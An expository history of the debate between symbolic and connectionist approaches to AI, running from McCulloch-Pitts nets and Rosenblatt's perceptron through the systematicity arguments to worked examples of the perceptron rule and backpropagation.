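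The cells in this paper still either fire or stay silent, and time passes in steps of one synaptic delay. But Pitts and McCulloch replaced most of the logic with the mathematics of transformations, and they now wanted nets that would keep working if thresholds, timing or local connections varied a little. A 1943 net has no such tolerance, since one missing synapse can turn "1 or 2" into a different formula. They argued that genes can fix only the statistical order of a brain, and that "original chaos must reign over nets that learn". But the nets in the paper do not learn. Pitts and McCulloch chose the connections themselves, and admitted that they could have chosen many of the details differently.

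### Learning returns

The psychologist Donald Hebb centred his theory on learning in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, a lasting change in one or both cells makes the first more effective at firing the second. Neurons that are often active together would in time form a "cell assembly". Its members would excite one another and could stay active after the stimulus had gone, and this activity could serve as an idea.

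Hebb's rule closely resembles the alterable synapse that McCulloch and Pitts had replaced with a loop. Hebb let the synapse change, and gave up the fixed structure and the logical formulas.

The resemblance does not show that he took the idea from them. As Piccinini points out, theorists had speculated since the late nineteenth century that learning changes the connections between neurons, although nobody observed such changes in the laboratory until the 1950s. In 1930, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie had already used closed loops to explain memory.

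Marvin Minsky, later a leader of symbolic AI, also started by working on networks that learn. By 1955 he had built a machine that simulated learning in neural nets and had written a doctoral thesis at Princeton on neural nets, including randomly connected ones.

Those facts come from his short biography in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the document that gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy, Minsky and their colleagues asked for money to bring ten men together for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Under "Neuron Nets", the third of their seven topics, they asked how to arrange hypothetical neurons to form concepts, and named Pitts and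 McCulloch, Rashevsky's group, Minsky and several others who had worked on the problem.

The topic before neuron nets was language. McCarthy and colleagues suggested that much of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules, an idea close to the later symbolic position. But they added that nobody had formulated it very precisely or worked out examples, while research on nets had already involved "considerable theoretical and experimental work". In 1955, then, the founders of AI regarded networks as the better developed of the two approaches, and they saw no need to choose between them. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four proposers, had helped to design a large commercial computer and was using computers to simulate nerve nets. Shannon's interests included switching circuits and machines that learn.

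### From logic to probability

Three years later the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt did choose. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a network that learns to classify patterns, and called his view of memory "connectionist". On this view, the brain retains what it has seen as new connections that make some responses more likely than others, rather than as a coded picture.

He complained that the success of symbolic logic and digital computers had led to many brain models that were merely "logical contrivances" for carrying out particular procedures. His examples included the models of McCulloch and Pitts and of Minsky. He argued that such models needed wiring and synchronisation far too exact to resemble a brain's, and that refining them would not help because biological intelligence required a different principle.

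Rosenblatt's perceptron has sensory points that respond to light, association units that receive connections from randomly scattered points, and response units that give the answer. The association units are recognisably McCulloch-Pitts neurons, except that inhibition subtracts from excitation instead of blocking it outright. The strength of a unit's output can also change with experience, under rules that Rosenblatt varied from one model to another.

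Because the connections are random, nobody can write down a formula for each cell as in Theorem I. One can still calculate how many cells will fire. Suppose every association unit has a threshold of 2, with three excitatory connections and one inhibitory connection, and light falls on half of a large retina:

- All three excitatory points are lit with probability 1/8. The unit then fires whether or not the inhibitory point is lit, because 3 − 1 = 2.
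- Exactly two excitatory points are lit with probability 3/8. The unit then fires only if the inhibitory point is dark, which has probability 1/2. This adds 3/16.

The total is 5/16, so about 310 of every 1,000 such units will fire. Rosenblatt used calculations like this to predict how well a perceptron would learn and how well it would handle new patterns. He credited Hebb as an inspiration but thought Hebb had never produced a model anyone could use to predict behaviour.

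He also acknowledged his own system's limits. It could learn to name the colour of a figure on the left and the shape of a figure on the right, but an instruction such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult because it depends on a relation between two things. He thought such instructions would require a system "more advanced in principle".

### Separate projects by 1958

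By the time Rosenblatt's article appeared, researchers had used programmable computers to produce the worked examples that the symbolic approach lacked in 1955. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the Dartmouth meeting with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems of logic. In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky founded the group that became the MIT AI Lab. Symbolic researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and judged the programs by the problems they solved. Rosenblatt instead studied the statistics of randomly connected units and how their responses changed with training.

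The two lines of research also had different institutions and funders. Rosenblatt worked at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory under a contract with the US Office of Naval Research. Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, which relied largely on US Air Force funding. Both sponsors were military, so they differed mainly in which office a researcher had to convince.

Newell, whose symbolic side had by then won the contest, later described the division as one between symbolic and "continuous" systems. He recalled that people who worked on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments while "the AI folk" went to computer science. Those computer science departments came later, and Stanford and Carnegie, for example, did not set up theirs until 1965. In 1958 both groups were using the same model of computer, the IBM 704. Rosenblatt's perceptrons were supposed to replace logical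 models of the brain, but he first tested them by simulating them on the 704's logic circuits. McCarthy's group was starting to write Lisp, the standard language of symbolic AI, for the same machine.

### The brain scientists' response

Neurophysiologists played little part in any of this. Lettvin wrote that the first theory in their field, however strange, should have stimulated their imagination, but that neurobiology ignored it entirely and its real heirs were in artificial intelligence. He was not always a reliable historian. He claimed that McCulloch and Pitts had not known of Turing's work when they wrote the paper, though the paper refers to it. But Piccinini largely agrees with him about how the theory was received, and suggests that neurophysiologists ignored it because it made no predictions they could test and had little to do with what they could measure. Even McCulloch and Pitts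 made no direct use of it in their later experiments, and many mathematically minded neuroscientists went back to Rashevsky's differential equations.

Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts published the best known of those experiments in 1959 as *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded impulses from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. As Kay summarises the results, the fibres responded to local patterns of variation in brightness, not simply to how bright the light was. They fell into four types, each responding to a different feature of the scene. One type responded best to small, dark, moving objects, such as flies.

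In the 1943 account of the heat illusion, the receptors only signal heat or cold, and the net behind them does all the interpretation. The frog's eye, by contrast, does a good deal of interpretation before anything reaches the brain. This finding was still compatible with the idea that neurons compute, since the optic fibres fired in all-or-none impulses and someone could design a McCulloch-Pitts net with the same responses. But the logical calculus had given no reason to expect these four types of fibre, which the experimenters had to discover by showing things to frogs. The results suggested that the brain is made of specialised parts fitted to the animal's way of life, and made it less likely that propositional logic would reveal how those parts work.

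The study also partly answered the question of what nervous activity is about, by connecting each type of fibre with something in the frog's surroundings. But the difficulty with the heat cell remains. A fibre that fires for a fly also fires for a small dark bead on a thread, so the recording alone cannot show whether its impulses mean "fly" or "small dark moving thing".

### One origin or several?

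The philosopher Margaret Boden argued in 1991 that connectionist and classical AI both originated in McCulloch and Pitts's theory, and Piccinini cites her view with approval. In *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, Olshausen and Hillar trace both digital computers and neural networks to the 1943 paper.

The case is weaker for symbolic AI. The documented link is through von Neumann's circuit designs, and Abraham reports that some historians have described the paper as integral to the design of digital computers. That is hard to accept in a strong sense, because Shannon's work had given engineers a logic of switching by 1938, and several groups were building computers before von Neumann wrote his draft. Symbolic programs also do not depend on circuit details. Newell and Simon first worked through the Logic Theorist on paper. They owed more to formal logic, and to the idea of a machine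 that follows coded instructions, than to any theory of neurons.

The paper's influence on connectionism is easier to see, because the perceptron used its threshold unit with only moderate changes. But Rashevsky's group was modelling neural networks before 1943, and connectionism's central idea, learning through changed connections, was older still. Rosenblatt named Hebb, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the British researchers Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby as the main sources of his assumptions, and in his article he cited McCulloch and Pitts mostly as an example of what to avoid.

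Boden's thesis is most convincing as a claim about one idea that both schools accepted, that the mind computes. Piccinini argues that before 1943 people thought of computing as one human activity among others, like cooking or walking. McCulloch and Pitts were the first to use the mathematical theory of computation to explain the mind and brain, and after them people could think of everything the mind does as computing. Shannon had made no such claim about his relays, nor had Rashevsky about his equations.

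## The case for symbols

If the mind computes, a theory of the mind has to state what it computes with. The symbolic school held that it computes with expressions made of symbols, and the school's first evidence was a working program, the Logic Theorist. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote it to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived parts of mathematics from logic. *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), the paper on the program's results, says they wanted to learn how people are able to solve difficult problems.

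### A program that found proofs

The Logic Theorist derived conclusions much as the clerk with the notepad did. It had five axioms and three basic kinds of step. Substitution puts a formula in place of every occurrence of a letter. Replacement exchanges a connective for its definition; *Principia* defines "if p then q" as "not p or q". Detachment is the clerk's rule for if-then statements.

Applying these steps to the axioms at random would produce endless theorems, few of them relevant. The program therefore worked backwards. To prove B, it searched the axioms and the theorems it already had for one of the form "if A then B", and made A its new goal. The theorem "p or not p" shows the method:

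1. No axiom or earlier theorem turns into "p or not p" by substitution alone, so the search is for an if-then statement that ends in it.
2. One axiom reads "if (p or q) then (q or p)". Putting "not p" for p and, at the same time, p for q gives "if (not p or p) then (p or not p)". The new goal is "not p or p".
3. By definition, "not p or p" is the same formula as "if p then p", an earlier theorem. Detachment now yields "p or not p".

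The search can also run into dead ends. Another axiom, "if q then (p or q)", gives "if not p then (p or not p)". That makes "not p" the new goal, which cannot be proved from the axioms because it is false whenever p is true.

History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia* and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. All 52 belong to propositional logic, so a truth table could have confirmed each one mechanically. The program was new because it found proofs, and did so without trying every possibility.

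### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Twenty years later, Newell and Simon turned this experience into a general claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into expressions. Its processes create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Some expressions designate processes, which the system can carry out. The definition fits general-purpose computers closely, as Newell and Simon intended.

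Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". By "general intelligent action" they meant action with the same scope as a human being's. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false.

Necessity means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. A single animal or machine that had the range of human intelligence but did not combine symbols into expressions would refute this.

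Sufficiency means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. Failed programs cannot refute this, since a better program may always be possible. A refutation would have to identify some part of human intelligence that no program can reproduce, or that none can reproduce fast enough to be useful.

Newell and Simon cited two decades of programs as evidence for sufficiency. Chess programs, for example, had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. They had taken many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver program from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems, and similar models had come to dominate research on problem solving and long-term memory. They also argued that no rival theory was specific enough to compete, but their survey of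 rivals covered behaviourism and Gestalt psychology and left out Rosenblatt's perceptrons.

The evidence that symbols are necessary for intelligence is weaker than the evidence that they are sufficient. A symbolic program that solves puzzles as people do shows that symbols could explain human thought, but not that nothing else could. It is also unclear what would count as a counterexample. Suppose a learning network became generally intelligent while running on an ordinary computer. The computer is a symbol system, so the case would support sufficiency. A connectionist would cite the same case against necessity, because the network's units and weights are not symbols. Settling the matter requires specifying the level at which the symbols are supposed to exist.

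### Knowledge written by hand

Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules, were the practical test of symbolic AI. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. Outside specialists rated its advice on a set of meningitis cases at least as highly as that of Stanford's own physicians.

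Such programs were hard to build, because somebody had to interview the experts and write down each rule. They were also brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside the area their rules covered. John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic that would kill the bacteria, but it had no rules about keeping the patient alive in the meantime, and the patient would die of dehydration long before the course ended.

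Douglas Lenat concluded that such programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he began a project called Cyc to supply it. His staff wrote down facts that everyone knows but encyclopaedias leave out, such as that a person who has died stays dead. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. After decades of work and millions of hand-written statements, Cyc had some specialised uses but had not become the general learner he wanted.

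Defenders of symbols can answer part of this. One complaint is that a rule-based program usually does nothing when no rule matches, while a person does something reasonable. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that symbolic systems don't need all-or-none rules. MYCIN supports this, since its rules carried numbers for how strongly the evidence favoured each conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed resistance to damage and noise to how the hardware implements the symbols. Neither reply addresses the cholera case, where MYCIN lacked knowledge that its builders could supply only by writing more rules.

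### Why no mind has only half a language

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument concerns the structure of human thought, so it does not depend on how well any program performs. They held that symbols must exist at the level at which mental states represent the world, and that what neurons do below that level is a matter of implementation.

They illustrated the difference between the schools with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The expression "A and B" on the tape contains the expression "A" as a part, but the node labelled "A and B" does not contain the node labelled "A". The labels are only for human readers, and changing them all would not affect how the machine runs.

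Their argument from productivity starts from the claim that people can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts with a finite brain. They can do so if thoughts consist of reusable parts, as when "Dan believes that" goes in front of any sentence to make another. A Turing machine can handle longer expressions with more tape and the same rules, but a network gets more memory only by adding units, which changes the network itself.

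The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland denied that human thought has this unlimited capacity. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although its grammar is correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and pointed out that everyone can follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses. Still, nobody has observed an infinite capacity, so they offered a second argument that does without it:

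1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. This holds for all human minds, so it is no accident, and a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. If thoughts are expressions made of reusable symbols, the explanation is easy. Both thoughts consist of the same three names and the same relation, so a mind with the parts for one has the parts for the other.
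4. A network can have both thoughts, but nothing in the principles of connectionism prevents it from having only one.
5. The mind is therefore a symbol system at the level at which it represents the world, and networks can at best explain how the brain implements it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example was "John loves the girl". The sentence about Ann comes from Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, which also describes a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store this language is as a list. But if every mind found to speak it had all four sentences, a list could not explain why, because a list can just as well leave one out.

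The four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb allow fifteen different languages with at least one sentence, and a list can store any of them. Suppose instead that a mind has names, the relation R, and a rule that R may stand between any two names, including a name and itself. The rule allows only three of the fifteen languages: aRa alone if the mind has only the name a, bRb alone if it has only b, and all four sentences if it has both.

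Fodor and Pylyshyn thus wanted an explanation as well as correct behaviour. They accepted that someone could build a network with a node for bRa whenever it has one for aRb, and that a connectionist could simply declare all brains to be like this. But they wanted to know what mechanism makes brains like this, and they knew of only one, a system of structured symbols.

The same reasoning applies to inference. People who infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network could have a separate node for each premise and connect only one of them to the conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that a network could equally well model a mind that draws such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

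Premise 3 is slightly too strong because, as Goodale and Mascarenhas concede, a symbolic system can also have gaps. If the grammar lets only a stand before R, the system has aRa and aRb but not bRa or bRb. They answer that this grammar is more complicated and needs some special reason, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument about which theory explains the facts most simply. It also gives connectionists a possible response. If learning reliably produced whole languages rather than fragments, it would be a mechanism of the sort that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. Experiments on how networks generalise would have to show whether it does.

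*Systematicity redux* sums up the challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind's structure. If it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system, it is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Smolensky accepted that systematicity is automatic in symbol systems but takes work to achieve in networks, and he tried to avoid both outcomes with his method for storing structures in patterns of activity.

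### Rules that apply to anything

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the case in terms of variables. An English speaker who meets the invented verb "to blick" knows that its past tense is "blicked". The rule is to add "-ed" to any stem. "Stem" is a variable, and applying the rule temporarily assigns "blick" to it, which is called variable binding. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argues that nearly every computer program depends on variables, instances, bindings between them and operations over variables. Such operations work on items the program has never encountered, because the programmer defined the operations for any item.

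One of Marcus's examples shows why a network might not learn such a rule. A network is trained to copy binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and all its training examples are even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 0010 paired with 0010 and 1010 with 1010 will expect 1011 to be paired with 1011, but a simple network trained by backpropagation tends to output 1010. Backpropagation changes the weight of a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was inactive in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output unit also learned to stay off, because the correct last digit was always 0.

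The argument is sound for this kind of network, but it does not cover networks that use the same weights for every digit, which would copy the last digit as they copy the others. Marcus's supporters can reply that the designer of such a network has built in an operation that applies to any position, which is what they mean by an operation over a variable. The disagreement is then about whether a network can learn such operations.

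According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), Marcus thinks the mind needs three things. One is variables. Another is a way to represent structure, so that "the book on the table" differs from "the table on the book". The third is a way to distinguish individuals from kinds, since keeping track of a particular cup takes more than knowing what cups are. Marcus describes symbolic operations over variables as only a partial solution.

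### How systematic are people?

Critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn have also attacked the claim that thought is systematic. Language has many idioms, and knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help someone understand the idiomatic sense of "the man kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic languages are, but they regarded idioms as exceptions.

Evidence from reasoning is harder to reconcile with the symbolic view. Griffiths and colleagues note that knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of logical validity in both people and language models. Many people accept the invalid inference "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. A mind that simply applied rules to the form of its thoughts would not make this mistake. People also use shortcuts when they combine rules in experiments,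 and Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks trained to behave symbolically fit the resulting mixture of answers better than purely symbolic models do.

The usual defence separates an ability from its use. Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that someone who once had an unpleasant experience with a man named Bill may react oddly to a sentence about him and still be able to understand it. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that people do better with difficult sentences when they have more time, or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they had the ability all along. But this defence can excuse any failure, and both sides can use it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some failures of networks on long inputs may also reflect limits on performance.

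The lapses refute the idea that people reason by form alone. They weaken the argument about Ann and Bill much less, because it requires only that anyone who understands one sentence can understand the other.

### A language of thought without the old argument

A recent defence of symbols hardly uses systematicity at all. Fodor had called the mind's symbol system a "language of thought". Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, describe such a language by six properties:

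- It has separate parts. One can delete "pink" from "pink square object" and keep the rest, whereas the part of a picture that shows the pink also shows the square.
- Roles are independent of what fills them, so "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- It applies predicates to things, as in "Mary is tall", to make something true or false.
- It has symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
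- Its expressions can serve in inferences automatically, without the help of English or any other spoken language.
- Its symbols can be abstract, such as one for "bottle" that specifies no shape or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that the six properties tend to occur together, though they do not require every language of thought to have all of them. They look for the properties in places that seem unlike language, such as vision.

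People tracking moving objects sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another. They can also forget a book's colour while remembering whether it was open, or the reverse. Both results suggest that the mind stores objects and their features separately and then binds them together. Preverbal infants can also forget an object's features and still keep track of the object.

Further evidence comes from comparing computer models with people. In one experiment, people learned invented words from examples. A word such as "wudsy" might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that relied on similarity to earlier examples matched people's answers poorly. Models with a full set of logical connectives did better, and those that also had words like "all" and "some" did better still. In another, French adults, French kindergarten children, and Himba adults with no formal schooling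 had to spot the odd shape in a group. A model that described each shape as a list of geometric properties matched their performance better than several deep neural networks did.

The models of word learning also partly address the complaint about hand-written knowledge. They use probability to find the combination of symbols that best explains the examples, so nobody has to write the definition of "wudsy" in advance. However, researchers still choose the basic symbols and the ways of combining them, and a model of a few invented words covers far less than the common sense that Cyc's staff tried to write down.

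Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim less than Fodor and Pylyshyn did. They accept that the mind may also contain images, associations and something like deep neural networks, and that networks may eventually match the same data. Even so, Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that separate parts, independent roles and logical operators fit human thinking badly. Carey (2023) doubts in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?* that animals and infants have symbols for words like "or". If she is right, people may get their logical symbols from language, and the six properties do not always occur together.

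The philosopher David Chalmers accepts more of the evidence, but thinks it supports only part of the symbolic position. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, he separates the claim that thoughts have structure from the claim that thinking is computation on symbols. He accepts the first claim, which he reads Quilty-Dunn and colleagues as defending, and rejects the second. Someone who agrees with him can grant that people store "pink" and "square" separately and still hold that a network produces their thoughts.

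## The case for learning networks

MYCIN and Cyc relied on knowledge that people had first put into words. Connectionists doubt that most knowledge can be given to a machine this way, since nobody can write down what they do when they recognise a face. They prefer to have a network learn from examples.

The McCulloch-Pitts networks of 1943 could not learn, because a designer had to fix every connection in advance. Connectionism adds graded weights and a procedure that adjusts them. The strength of the case for connectionism depends on how much such a procedure can discover by itself.

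### Learning from mistakes

In Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, active units simply gained strength. Rosenblatt (1962) analysed a better rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake. *Perceptrons* (2024), a chapter of university course notes, gives the modern version, in which +1 stands for true and −1 for false. A unit with inputs x1 and x2 computes

s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

and answers "true" if s is above 0 and "false" if it is below. The bias b is a weight on an extra input that is always 1, and does the work of a threshold. After a correct answer nothing changes. After a mistake, or if s is exactly 0, every weight changes:

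new weight = old weight + (correct answer × input)

Here is the rule learning "or", with all weights starting at 0.

| x1, x2 | Correct answer | w1, w2, b before | s | w1, w2, b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0: mistake | 1, 1, −1 |
| −1, +1 | +1 | 1, 1, −1 | −1: mistake | 0, 2, 0 |
| +1, −1 | +1 | 0, 2, 0 | −2: mistake | 1, 1, 1 |
| +1, +1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3: correct | 1, 1, 1 |

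A second pass through the examples gives sums of −1, 1, 1 and 3, all on the correct side of 0, so learning stops.

According to the convergence theorem, if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, and every example keeps coming round, the rule reaches a correct setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. This isn't obvious, because correcting one example can make another worse, and the corrections might undo each other for ever. The second correction in the table, for instance, moved the third example's sum from −1 to −2. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof and remarked that earlier ones had been cloudy enough to make reasonable people doubt the theorem.

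The proof treats the weights as a vector that starts at zero. Let w* be a vector of length 1 that classifies every example correctly with a margin of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest example.

- Each correction moves the weights at least γ in the direction of w*. After n corrections their length is at least nγ.
- A correction happens only when the weights point the wrong way for that example, or at right angles to it, so it adds at most R² to their squared length. After n corrections the squared length is at most nR².

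Both can hold only if n²γ² ≤ nR², which means n ≤ R²/γ². For "or", R² is 3 and the best γ² is 1/3, so the rule can make at most nine mistakes. In the table it made three.

The same bound limits errors on new examples if they come from the same source as the training examples and one setting of the weights can classify all the examples correctly. After N training examples, the chance of a mistake on a new one is at most the average value of R²/γ² divided by N + 1. If that average is 9, 899 examples reduce the chance to at most 1 per cent.

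The theorem applies only when a correct setting of the weights exists, and none exists for "exactly one of p and q". Rosenblatt proved that some perceptron can learn any classification of on-off patterns, but his construction needs a separate association unit for every possible pattern, which means more than a million units for a retina of 20 points. He also showed that even random changes, made only after mistakes, would eventually reach a solution if one was attainable and the weights had finitely many settings. A guarantee of eventual success is therefore weak, and the bound on the number of mistakes is more useful.

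### Passing the error back

In these perceptrons, only the last layer of connections learns. The association units have fixed connections, so getting useful features takes luck, a great many units or a designer. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed how to train the units between input and output, which they called hidden units because the task does not specify what they should do. They acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants of the method.

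All-or-none firing gets in the way here. A slight change to a weight usually has no effect on whether a unit fires, so there is no telling which slight changes would help. Rumelhart and colleagues used units with a smooth response:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A unit's output y is 0.5 when its total weighted input x is 0. It rises towards 1 as x increases and falls towards 0 as x decreases.

A simple network has inputs p and q, hidden units A and B, and one output unit. All the weights from the inputs are 0, the weight from A to the output unit is 2, and the weight from B to the output unit is −2. There are no biases. The example is p = 1 and q = 0, with correct output d = 1.

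1. In the forward pass, A and B each receive 0 and so produce 0.5. The output unit receives 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 and also produces 0.5.
2. The error is E = ½(y − d)² = 0.125. It changes with the output at a rate of y − d = −0.5, so raising the output would reduce it.
3. The backward pass starts at the output unit. The slope of its response is y(1 − y) = 0.25, so the error changes with the unit's total input at a rate of −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125.
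4. The rate for each weight into the output unit is that figure times the signal the connection carried, or −0.125 × 0.5 = −0.0625 for both.
5. The rate for each hidden unit's output is −0.125 times its weight to the output unit, which gives −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B. Multiplying by their slopes of 0.25 gives −0.0625 and +0.0625 for their total inputs.
6. Multiplying by p = 1 gives −0.0625 for the weight from p to A and +0.0625 for the weight from p to B. The rates for both weights from q are 0, because q was 0.
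7. Every weight now moves against its rate, by an amount that depends on a chosen step size. With a step size of 1, the weights from A and B become 2.0625 and −1.9375, and the weights from p become 0.0625 to A and −0.0625 to B.

The same inputs now give 0.531 instead of 0.5. Training repeats this for all the examples, often over a thousand times. If a hidden unit feeds several others, step 5 adds up their contributions.

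The perceptron rule lacked step 5. Nobody specifies what A should detect. Its correction depends only on how its activity affected the error, so it gradually comes to detect whatever feature helps reduce that error. In the example, A has begun to respond to p and B to the absence of p. They began to respond differently only because their outgoing weights differed. Two hidden units with identical weights would always receive identical corrections, which is why training starts from small random weights.

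Rumelhart and colleagues, for example, trained a network with six inputs and two hidden units to report whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence of symmetry, so direct connections from the inputs to the output cannot detect it. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, each hidden unit had learned weights in the ratio 1:2:4 on each side of the middle, with equal and opposite weights for mirror positions. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel to zero. Because of the ratio, each of the eight possible patterns on one side gives a different total, which only its mirror image can cancel.

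But the guarantee no longer holds, because the procedure can settle on weights that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely happened in practice, and only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

### Twenty-four relatives

The symmetry network found features of a pattern. Geoffrey Hinton, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know whether a network could also find the concepts behind a set of facts. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and the same structure. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to activate the unit for the second person.

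Each person and each relationship had its own input unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. It does not encode similarities between people. But the 24 units for people fed into only six hidden units, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern of activity over those six. This is a distributed representation, in which each unit helps represent many people.

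Hinton trained the network for 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, then examined the six units. One separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the training facts. None of the six units encoded a person's sex, probably because the relationship alone determines whether the answer is a man or a woman.

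Such features allow what Hinton called micro-inferences. A hidden unit might respond to "first person old, relationship between people of the same age" and activate "second person old". The unit would help with many facts without storing any of them. The features English, female and one generation older narrow Colin's possible aunts to three people, one of whom is his mother.

Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights. Simple association would have done badly, because the first person in each of these facts had appeared in training only with answers other than the correct one. The experiment shows that a network can generalise from features it has learned on its own, but eight answers about two tiny families are too few to show how reliably.

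Symbolists can also point out that Hinton gave the network separate groups of units for the first person, the relationship and the second person, so it did not have to discover those roles. The network also uses different units for Colin as first person and Colin as second person, and nothing in it connects them. Hinton recognized this problem and asked how we know that the John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with the John in "Mary divorced John". He proposed a mechanism to translate between representations, which this network did not have and which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn would demand two years later.

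### Rules that nobody stored

The broader theory appeared the same year in two volumes, *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Rogers and McClelland, looking back about 25 years later, describe the volumes as addressing the shortcomings of the then-dominant symbolic approach. The opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, argues that most everyday thinking has to satisfy many loose constraints at once. A person reaching for a knob beside a coffee cup takes account of the cup, the knob, the desk and the starting position of the arm. Neurons are too slow to work through such constraints one at a time. Each extra constraint would also slow a sequential machine, while people get faster when they have more information.

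The chapter's best-known claim is that behaviour can follow a rule that is not stored anywhere. One of its examples is a network for reading words, with units for letters and for whole words that excite or inhibit each other. The network settles on E when it is shown the non-word YEAD with the second letter partly hidden, so that it could be E or F. The units for YEAR, BEAD, HEAD and similar words become slightly active and together support E, while no similar word supports F. The network behaves as if it had a rule of English spelling, but it contains only units for letters and words. McClelland and colleagues made the same claim about a network that learned to form past tenses.

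They also located knowledge in the connections. A conventional program finds a stored item and copies it into working memory. In a network, the weights recreate a pattern when part of it appears. Suppose four units represent the sight of a rose with activities of +1 or −1, and four others represent its smell. If each weight is a quarter of the product of the two activities it connects, the sight of the rose gives each smell unit four contributions of 0.25 with the correct sign, which add up to the correct activity of +1 or −1. The same sixteen connections can also store the sight and smell of a steak if its weights are added to the rose's. Each sight still produces the correct smell, as long as the two sights are uncorrelated.

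This also explains why the network's performance, unlike that of the 1943 nets, degrades gradually when units fail. If one of the four sight units is silent, every smell unit still has the correct sign, at a strength of 0.75. If one sight unit has the wrong sign, the strength is 0.5.

McClelland and colleagues accepted that, over seconds and minutes, thought moves from one idea to the next, and that rules may describe these steps well enough. They compared their networks to subatomic particles, whose existence does not make chemistry false. But they expected symbolic descriptions to be only approximate and to fail where human thinking is most flexible.

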